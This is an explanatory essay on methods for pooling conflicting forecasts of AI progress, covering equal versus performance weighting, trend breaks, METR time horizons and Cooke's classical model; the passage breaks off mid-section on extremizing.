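# How to combine conflicting AI forecasts when the trend may be breaking

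## The conflicting forecasts, and what it means for a trend to break

Forecast pooling, or forecast combination, means turning several forecasts of the same event or quantity into one. Economists and meteorologists do it routinely. It is especially needed in artificial intelligence, where informed people disagree by decades about when machines will match human professionals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives forecasts from spring 2026 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, put it in 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, put it in 2047. Half a year later, the AI Futures Project, the research group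 behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published far earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, falls in between, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

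Some of these forecasts are for different events. The LEAP question was about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a year, assuming it happens. Their median year of 2050 is therefore conditional, and the unconditional even-odds date is later. Treating the experts' medians as one person's forecast gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, their upper quartile. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

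The AI Futures Project uses three milestones of increasing capability. The first, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. An August revision made the group's dates slightly earlier. The second milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is the subject of the 2027 forecast. A company that no longer needs human researchers presumably has little need for human programmers, so the November forecast also implies an earlier date for the Automated Coder. The third, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, which makes it the closest of the three to LEAP's AGI. Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65%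 chance of arriving before 2028. All the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed the same event, an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it a probability of about 20%, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

Forecasts also move quickly. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. The largest single cause of the shift was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.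 Other readers moved less, or toward a different milestone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, came to expect AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that faster AI research is not evidence of how easily AI will master everything else.

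### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys such as LEAP collect the judgment of specialists, who know the technology but have mostly not had their forecasting skill tested. Superforecasters have tested forecasting skill but often no special knowledge of AI. A trend fit extends a line drawn through past measurements, which seems to require neither kind of judgment. A structural model describes how inputs such as computing power and research labor produce progress, and forecasters use it to simulate the result.

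The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model is structural, and it also pools three estimates of when an Automated Coder will arrive. One is based on how much AI speeds up programmers, another on the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third on the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results using those weights.

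Prediction markets supply another kind of forecast. A typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% probability. The newest kind comes from AI forecasters, which are language models that search for news on a question and return a probability, often the average of many runs.

Forecasters influence one another. Traders read surveys, survey panelists read trend reports, and modelers listen to other modelers. For instance, Kokotajlo could have used Anthropic's staff surveys to estimate that the part of programmers' speed-up above 1x was doubling about every three and a half months, but used five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher who thought growth was slower. That may well be good judgment, but it means that two forecasts from this circle carry less information than two independent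 forecasts would.

### Two measures of progress

Much of the argument relies on two data series. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length means the time a human expert would need, not the time the AI takes. METR runs a model on software tasks of many lengths and, because success falls as tasks get longer, can estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts this length at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. The confidence interval is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had timed humans on only five of them.

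Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so people plot them on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis that extends to 320 minutes, the first GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would be indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line. The line's slope shows how fast time horizons are doubling, and it bends if that pace changes.

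A doubling time can be converted into a date, so a trend can be compared directly with a panel's forecasts. LEAP panelists forecast when an AI would first reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. In METR's fit to models released since 2023, the 50% horizon doubles every 131 days. If the 80% horizon doubles at the same pace, it will reach eight hours in March 2027. For the same event, the median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

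The other series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It exists because single benchmarks wear out. A test on which every model scores near zero cannot rank them, and neither can one on which they all score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore fits one statistical model to about 40 benchmarks at once. Each AI model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-curve, which in its standard logistic form is

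score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases. The benchmarks cover overlapping sets of models, so the fit can compare two models that never took the same test. This assumes that one number can represent capability. On the published scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 126 points and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) has 162. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis because it already behaves like a logarithm. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

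### Pooling and scoring

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 60%. The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to take their mean, 35%. This is a linear pool, the statistical term for a weighted average of probabilities, with equal weights. A log-odds pool instead converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and averages the logarithms of the odds. Here the odds are 0.11 and 1.5. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking their geometric mean, 0.41, which converts back to a probability of 29%.

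| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60% | 35% | 35% | 29% |
| 10%, 15%, 60% | 28% | 15% | 24% |
| 1%, 60% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 20%, 50% | 35% | 35% | 33% |

The median ignores how far the outlying forecast is from the others, which limits the influence of a crank but also of someone who has noticed what the others missed. The log-odds pool gives confident forecasts more influence than the mean does. Moving one forecast from 10% to 1% lowers the mean by less than five percentage points but cuts the log-odds pool by more than half. A forecast of exactly zero would make the pool zero regardless of the other forecasts. When all the forecasts are moderate, the choice of method hardly matters, as in the last row, which combines Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts and takes "more than 50%" as 50%.

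Some people who pool forecasts also extremize the result, which means moving it away from 50%. They reason that forecasters who each hold a different piece of the evidence will each stay too close to 50%, and so will their average. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5, for example, turns the 29% into 21%. Extremizing is unwarranted if the forecasters all relied on the same evidence.

When combining forecasts of dates, averaging the medians can give a different picture from averaging the probability distributions. If one forecaster's median is 2028 and the other's is 2050, the midpoint is 2039, a year that neither may think especially likely. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the two forecasters assign to each year, so it keeps the peaks of both distributions.

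Researchers commonly compare forecasters after the fact using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 35% scores 0.12 if the event does not happen and 0.42 if it does, while a forecast of 29% scores 0.08 or 0.50. Saying 50% every time guarantees 0.25. Forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which will take a long time for a forecast of AGI in 2050.

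### Four kinds of break

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a series. Economists call it a structural break, and the period in which one trend holds is a regime. One model with a surprising result is not enough to establish a break, because the next few models may return to the old trend.

A trend can jump in level, when a new technique lifts performance once and growth then resumes at its old pace. Growth can also speed up, as it might if AI began to do a large share of AI research. A slowdown is just as possible, whether from shortages of money, chips or data or from a deliberate pause. Forecasters sometimes assume a slowdown before it appears in the data. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project estimated the current rate at five- to sevenfold because it expected growth to slow soon.

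The fourth kind is a change in what the measure captures, which can happen even if the AI systems haven't changed. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A measure can also make progress appear to slow, because scores on a nearly exhausted benchmark flatten out however fast the models are improving.

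Real breaks can mix these types. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting ECI scores of ordinary language models and another to those of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in September 2024. The line for ordinary models climbs 6 points a year, while the line for reasoning models climbs 14 and starts about 5 points higher. Extending the older line to June 2026 would have given a forecast of about 144, but the best model scored 162. The initial jump accounts for about 5 points of that miss. The difference in slope accounts for the rest and adds nearly 8 points to the miss every year. If growth now drops back to 6 points a year, a forecast that extends the 14-point line would become too high at the same rate.

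A forecaster's error bars offer little protection against a break in the trend, because they leave out the chance that one will happen. They usually reflect only the scatter of past points around the old trend line and the uncertainty about where that line runs.

When a series grows exponentially, an error in its assumed growth rate compounds. Over 28 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 128-fold. Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes making this kind of error in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and raised the median forecast to 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much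 too conservative. But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so by itself it was weak evidence that the trend had broken.

Ordinary disagreement is fairly easy to handle when combining forecasts, because some are too high, others are too low, and the errors partly cancel. When a trend breaks, everyone who relied on it errs in the same direction, and the track records forecasters built up before the break may become less informative. People who combine forecasts have five main ways of dealing with this. Equal weighting gives every forecast the same weight, on the view that trying to pick the better forecasters adds more error than it removes. Performance weighting gives more weight to people who have been more accurate on resolved questions. Trend extrapolation extends the measured series without using anyone's opinion. A fourth approach is to adopt the forecast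 of a market or an AI forecaster, which can update on news within hours. The fifth is to change the weights as evidence of a break comes in, and to report separate scenarios for a trend that holds, one that speeds up and one that slows down.

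## The case for weighting all forecasts equally

Equal weighting can look like a refusal to learn. If one forecaster has made smaller errors than another, that forecaster should presumably count for more, and there is an exact answer to how much more. The economists Bates and Granger worked it out for two forecasts in 1969. Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let s1 and s2 be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two forecasters' errors, and r the correlation between them. The weight on the first forecast that minimizes the variance of the combined error is

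w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2),

and the second forecast gets the rest, 1 − w.

If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the formula gives each a weight of one half, whatever the correlation. If their errors are uncorrelated, each gets a weight inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. A positive correlation shifts weight toward the better forecaster, because the other adds less new information. When the correlation r exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger one, the worse forecaster's weight turns negative. Anyone who knew s1, s2 and r exactly could combine the forecasts and never do worse, on average, than the better of the two.

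In practice people have to estimate these numbers from past errors, and the resulting weights often do worse than a simple average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and calls it a unanimous conclusion that simple schemes are hard to beat. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, ahead of many far more elaborate methods.

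### What it costs to estimate a weight

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, traced the problem to errors in the estimated weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derived the cost. If the estimate of w is independent of the new forecasts y1 and y2, the combined forecast has the variance it would have with a fixed weight, plus an extra term:

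var(w) · var(y1 − y2).

The first factor is the uncertainty in the estimated weight. The second reflects how much the forecasts differ, since a wrong weight has no effect when both forecasts are the same. A fixed weight of one half has no uncertainty, so the extra term is zero. If the forecasts and the weight are estimated from the same data, as they often are, the combination can also be biased even though neither forecast is.

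Suppose the first forecaster's typical error is 1, the second's is 1.2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. The best weight on the first forecast is then 0.72, which gives an error variance of 0.922. Equal weights give 0.97, so even perfect weighting would reduce the variance by only 5%. Here var(y1 − y2) is exactly 1, so a standard error of 0.22 in w adds 0.22², or 0.048, to the variance and cancels the gain. The best weight is also 0.22 away from one half. For two forecasts, equal weights do better whenever the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than this distance.

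According to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating weights for m forecasters from T resolved questions raises the expected squared error by a fraction of approximately (m − 1)/T. This formula can be used to calculate how many questions are needed to keep the increase below a chosen level. For the two forecasters in the example, the fraction is approximately 1/T.

| Comparable resolved questions | Error variance with estimated weights | With equal weights |
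|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 19 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The estimated weights need about 19 questions to break even. With ten, they do worse than the first forecaster alone, whose error variance is 1. The break-even point depends heavily on the gap in skill. If the second forecaster's errors were 10% larger than the first's instead of 20%, it would take about 70 questions, and if they were twice as large, a handful would be enough.

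Claeskens and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two forecasts of an artificial series and estimated the weight from 30 past observations. Using the estimated best weight raised the error variance by 3–4% when the forecasts were about equally accurate, but lowered it by up to about 15% when their accuracy differed a lot.

Much of the damage comes from estimating the correlation. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring it and using only the size of each forecaster's errors. In the example, this would give the first forecast a weight of 0.59 and still capture about two-thirds of the possible gain. In simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, this simpler weight lost about 1% at worst when the forecasts were equally good, and it kept most of the benefit when one was much better.

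Every additional forecaster adds another weight to estimate. Elliott and Liao generated random patterns of correlation among seven equally accurate forecasters, excluding negative correlations. With 100 resolved questions, nearly all the potential gains from optimal weights were smaller than the accuracy lost to errors in estimating those weights, and with 200 questions, 90% of the gains were still smaller.

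### The short record in AI

None of the AGI forecasts from LEAP, the AI Futures Project or Erdil has resolved, so nobody can measure their errors yet. A track record has to come from shorter-term questions, such as what the best benchmark score or time horizon will be in three months. A quarterly question would resolve at most nine times between September 2024, when the speed-up began with reasoning models, and the end of 2026. With nine resolved questions, the estimated weights in the example would give an error variance of 1.02, clearly worse than equal weights.

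Asking ten questions a quarter wouldn't provide ten times as much information. One unexpectedly strong model can break the records on many benchmarks at once. A forecaster who expected slow progress will then be wrong about all of them, and those misses together are closer to one piece of evidence than to many.

The argument from scarce data assumes that forecasters differ only modestly in skill, which seems true of professional economic forecasters. When Elliott and Liao compared pairs of forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, most pairs had similar error variances, and the errors were positively correlated in every pair. AI forecasters may be less alike. If some of them make errors twice as large as others do, the difference could show up even in a short record, and weighting them equally would lose a lot of accuracy.

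### Evidence from economic surveys

The European Central Bank surveys professional forecasters every quarter, which gives researchers a much longer record than anyone has for AI. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used this survey to compare the simple average with many alternatives, including trimmed means, weights based on past performance and statistical estimates of the best weights. Few alternatives beat the average for GDP growth or unemployment, though more did for inflation.

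When researchers try many methods, though, some will do well by luck. After correcting for this, Genre and colleagues warned against assuming that the improvements would last. But an earlier version of their study, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (2010), found that the gain for inflation appeared significant even after such a correction.

Other researchers have beaten the average on the same survey, usually by limiting how far the data can move the weights. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (2012) finds that optimal weights are viable, even with many forecasters, if they must be positive and add up to one. In *Double spike Dirichlet priors for structured weighting* (2020), the simple average had a typical error of 1.502 in predicting GDP growth across 70 surveys of 23 forecasters. One method that chose weights from past data did worse, at 1.542.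 Another, which pulled the weights toward a simple structure, reached 1.450, about 3.5% better than the average.

In the US survey, Elliott and Liao examined 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods. On new data, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups. This is a weaker result than the word "puzzle" suggests, but it means estimating weights was about as likely to hurt as to help.

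The tests that researchers use to compare methods can also miss real differences. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated data in which the best weight on the first of two forecasts was 0.25, far from the 0.5 that equal weighting gives it. They then ran the usual test of whether equal weights were less accurate than estimated ones. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the difference less than half the time. A researcher with 70 quarterly surveys would therefore miss a real advantage more often than not, and some methods that seemed not to beat the simple average did beat it, but the tests failed to detect this. Defenders of equal weights can reply that a difference so hard to detect is unlikely to matter much in practice.

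Frazier and colleagues show that the puzzle disappears if researchers estimate the forecasting models and the weights in a single step. *The Simulacrum* (2026) instead trains a neural network to estimate weights, using artificial series built with known weights. Both solutions work for forecasts that come from statistical models, but a LEAP panelist's forecasts don't come from a model that researchers can re-estimate.

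### When the forecasters trade places

All these calculations assume that s1, s2 and r stay the same, but a trend break can change all three. Suppose someone has learned the best weight in the example perfectly and puts 0.72 on the first forecaster. Then the forecasters' typical errors swap, to 1.2 for the first and 1 for the second. Equal weights still give an error variance of 0.97, but the learned weight now gives 1.115. This loss of 0.145 relative to equal weights is three times the earlier gain of 0.048. If the chance of such a swap is above one in four, equal weights therefore have the lower expected error variance.

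A reversal of this kind is quite plausible in AI. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend will look much better than those who expect it to bend, whether up or down, until it bends.

Hendry and Clements (2004) made a more general version of this argument, summarized in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015). They argued that when all the forecasting models are wrong in some way and the variables they rely on suddenly shift, methods that aim for the best weights may do worse than a simple average. According to Wang and colleagues, breaks are also a common reason for combining forecasts at all. Some models adapt to a change faster than others, so a mixture is less exposed to a break than any single model.

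Qian and colleagues tested how much breaks matter by simulating a series of 150 points whose behavior changed after the 50th and again after the 100th. Six simple models predicted each point from the values just before it, and several methods combined their predictions. One weighted each model by the inverse of its past squared errors. Another, called AFTER, was designed to match the best single model by shifting weight toward models with the best records. A third used regression to estimate the best weights. The table shows each method's average squared error over the last 100 points relative to that of equal weights, so a number below 1 means the method was more accurate than equal weights.

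| Method | Full history | Last 40 points | Last 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse squared errors | 1.005 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| AFTER | 1.047 | 0.991 | 0.952 |
| Regression | 1.026 | 1.060 | 1.64 |

Equal weights beat every method that learned from the full history. But when the methods used only the last 20 points, two of the three beat equal weights, by 2% and 5%. Regression became far worse because it had to estimate too much from too little data. That result is very uncertain, though (standard error 0.42).

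So breaks are a good argument against weights based on old data, but a much weaker one against weights based on recent data. For AI forecasts, this difference may not help much yet, because twenty data points is more than twice as many as a quarterly question could have produced since reasoning models appeared. Equal weights also don't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

### Who gets a vote

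Anyone who weights forecasts equally still has to decide which forecasts to include. Qian and colleagues think the simple average's reputation is partly due to economists having already removed the bad forecasts. In another of their simulations, AFTER beat equal weights by less than 1% when only the best tenth of the models remained in the pool, and by 3% to 6% when 80% of them remained. Anyone can publish an AI forecast, so a pool of everything available would be closer to the 80% case.

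Qian and colleagues also distinguish two situations that call for different methods. In the first, each forecaster has part of the relevant information, and the average can be better than any single forecast. In the second, one forecaster already has essentially the right model, and averaging in the others makes its forecast worse. The case for equal weights is strongest in the first. AI experts, superforecasters and trend models seem to draw on different information, but it is also possible that only one of them is right about what is happening. Because it is often hard to tell which situation applies, Qian and colleagues propose treating the simple average as one more forecaster and judging it on its record against AFTER and regression.

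Equal weighting also overcounts duplicate forecasts. When Qian and colleagues added an exact duplicate of an existing forecast to a pool, the equal-weight average got worse, while AFTER hardly changed. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, for an average of 40%. If two close colleagues of the second forecaster also publish 60%, the average rises to 50%, even though they may have no new evidence. Averaging within each circle first, and then across circles, would bring it back to 40%. This matters when pooling forecasts from close-knit groups such as the AI Futures Project.

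Elliott and Liao found that, among equally accurate forecasters with positively correlated errors, equal weights do worst when some forecasters are near-copies of others. The best remedy is to discard the copies and average the rest equally. They tested a method that picks the best subset of five forecasters from their record on 100 resolved questions. When three of the five were nearly identical, choosing a subset reduced the squared error from the plain average's 1.66 to 1.52. When only one was redundant, the plain average had a slightly lower error, 1.28 against 1.30.

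Equal weighting also leaves open which average to use. Five forecasts for the arrival of AGI of 2027, 2029, 2030, 2040 and 2100 have a mean of 2045 and a median of 2030. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme forecasts at each end before averaging, would be 2033 if it dropped one at each end. The single forecast of 2100 makes the mean later than the other four forecasts. If that forecast had been "never", the mean would be undefined, but the median would still be 2030.

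Research has not settled whether the mean or the median is more accurate. Of the studies that Wang and colleagues review, some found the mean more accurate, others found the median more accurate, and one found no significant difference. Trimming looks most useful when forecasts vary widely, as forecasts of AGI do.

In theory, the median and the trimmed mean do better than the mean when extreme forecasts are mostly mistakes, such as misread questions or careless guesses. When errors follow a normal distribution, extreme forecasts contain real information, so ignoring them makes the combined forecast less accurate. With many independent forecasts of that kind, the median's error variance is about 57% higher than the mean's.

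A break may change which of these descriptions fits, because the first people to notice it will give forecasts far from the others. Suppose five members of a 50-person panel see a slowdown coming and give the five latest dates. A trimmed mean that drops five forecasts at each end will be the same whether those five expect a delay of two years or twenty.

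## The case for weighting forecasters by their record

Whether a track record is worth using depends on how much forecasters differ in skill, because large differences show up after a handful of resolved questions and small ones take many more. Supporters of performance weights think large, lasting differences are common and that a fairly short test can identify the much better forecasters.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether differences in experts' performance could be luck. They used data from 49 panels, on subjects such as ice sheets and food-borne illness, in which 530 experts had answered questions from their own fields and put numbers on their uncertainty. About three-quarters of the experts did this so badly that their probabilities would fail a standard statistical test at the 5% level.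 The researchers then shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each made-up expert a randomly chosen real expert's answer to every question. If nobody had lasting skill, shuffling would make no difference, and the real panel's average score would beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. In about a fifth of the panels, the differences may still have been noise.

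### Cooke's classical model

These panels used the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. An analyst asks the experts the questions of interest, which nobody can answer yet, and about ten seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. One seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For every question, each expert gives a median and a 90% range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

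Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains how the scoring works. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true answers will fall below the range, 45% between the bottom of the range and the median, 45% between the median and the top, and 5% above. Call these expected shares p1 to p4, and let s1 to s4 be the actual shares over N seed questions. The analyst calculates

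2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a value at least this large through bad luck. It comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the score for ten seed questions, assuming that the misses fall equally above and below the range and the other answers equally on either side of the median.

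| True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert could get a respectable calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score. This measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution that covers everyone's answers. Halving the width of the 90% ranges roughly doubles it. The expert's weight in a linear pool is proportional to

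w = calibration score × information score,

or is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and keeps the one whose pool gets the highest product of the two scores on the seed questions.

Calibration affects an expert's weight far more than information does. An expert who missed on six of the ten questions would need an information score over 400 times as high to get the same weight as one who missed on two. This discourages overconfidence, but it also makes the weights unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Twelve experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven had all the weight for some sets of questions and none for others.

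### Testing the weights on new questions

A performance-weighted pool naturally does well on the questions used to set its weights, so *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) tested such pools on other questions. Because the questions of interest rarely resolve, researchers have to set the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, and chance alone would produce nine or more wins about 21% of the time. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split the questions in half, and tested the weights from each half on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons.

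Testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Colson and Cooke show this with a coin in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the researcher leaves out one tails, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one, and the weighted average of their forecasts gives the omitted tails a chance of only 32%. Whichever toss is left out, its actual result gets the same low probability, so the weighted average seems less accurate than it would be on new tosses.

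Colson and Cooke analyzed 33 later studies with 7 to 17 seed questions each. For each study, they set the weights using about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a higher average product of calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.001). When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, performance weights scored higher in 42.

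The performance-weighted pools had somewhat worse calibration, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. A narrow range for AI progress is more useful while the trend holds, but more likely to miss the outcome if the trend breaks.

Cooke invented the method and helped write both studies, though the data are public. Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, the most extensive test, by Eggstaff and colleagues, found a significant advantage for performance weights across 62 studies. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 older studies but no significant difference when they expanded the sample to 40. Colson and Cooke point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's numbers and those from the standard software.

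The gain is also smaller for someone who wants only a single best estimate. Across the seed questions in the 49 studies, the average of the experts' medians typically had errors 65% larger than the median of the performance-weighted pool and 46% larger than an equal-weight pool of the experts' whole distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling distributions instead of medians. Performance weights added only about 13%, even on the same questions used to set them.

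### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, more than 25,000 people made over a million forecasts of events such as elections and a possible Greek exit from the eurozone, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Five academic teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year.

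After the first year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them in elite teams. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that their accuracy did not fall back toward the average in either of the next two years, over hundreds of questions on many subjects. It should have fallen if their first-year success had been mostly luck.

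Superforecasters shared news and questioned their teammates more than other participants did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Some of their later accuracy may therefore have come from working with other good forecasters. This possibility weakens the evidence that each person's skill persisted unaided, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants accurate forecasts.

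When pooling forecasts, the project gave more weight to people who had better records and who updated their forecasts more often. It also discounted old forecasts. In one analysis, a forecast lost 40% of its weight each day. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists the new pooling algorithms as one of five reasons for the project's success. The other four are finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams and creating the elite teams. The project's victory alone can't show how much the weights contributed.

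Weighting forecasters by how often they update is practical for AI because it does not require any questions to resolve. The forecasters who revise most often may be the ones paying attention. However, people can also revise often because they overreact to every new model, so someone would still have to check whether frequent updaters are more accurate about AI.

### What counts as a good record

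The choice of scoring method can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Cooke imagines two people who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. Cooke's calibration score strongly favors the first person, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke considers this a reason not to weight forecasters by scores like the Brier score. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the second person knows much more about the weather but gives forecasts too close to 50%.

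Even with an agreed score, the most accurate people are not always the most useful ones to add to a pool. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead measure how much each forecaster improves the crowd. Their score for a yes-or-no event is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, so 100 is perfect and a forecast of 50% always gets 75. A forecaster's contribution is the crowd's score with that person included minus its score without them, averaged over the events they forecast:

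Cⱼ = average of (S − S₋ⱼ).

Suppose three people give an event a 30% chance and a fourth gives it 70%. The crowd's average is 40%, and if the event happens, the crowd scores 64. Without the fourth person it would have scored 51, so that person's contribution is +13. Each of the other three contributes about −4. Someone who always repeats the crowd's average contributes zero, however accurate the crowd is. Contribution weights therefore give little weight to forecasters who add nothing new, whereas equal weighting counts them as much as anyone else. Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

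They tested this on 104 current events from a public forecasting website, using the 420 volunteers who had forecast at least ten of them. For each event, they calculated the weights from all the other events.

| Weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 77.4 |
| Equal | 83.7 |
| Equal, positive contributors only | 86.5 |
| Contribution | 88.3 |

Weighting by past accuracy did worse than not weighting. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose which events to forecast and could score well by choosing easy ones. Most of the gain from contribution weights came from deciding whom to include rather than from the exact weights.

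Budescu and Chen then applied the weights to 90 newer events, updating them each time an event resolved. Contribution weights beat equal weights on 71 of the 90. On the 16 economic events, though, contribution weights had a lower average score than equal weights, 78.6 against 83.7. The method depends on somebody in the crowd having expertise. When Budescu and Chen applied it to the European Central Bank's survey, it improved the inflation forecasts, but for GDP growth both the weighted and unweighted pools did worse than giving every outcome the same probability.

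### Extremizing the pool

A pool of good forecasters can still be too timid. Extremizing corrects this by replacing the pooled probability p with

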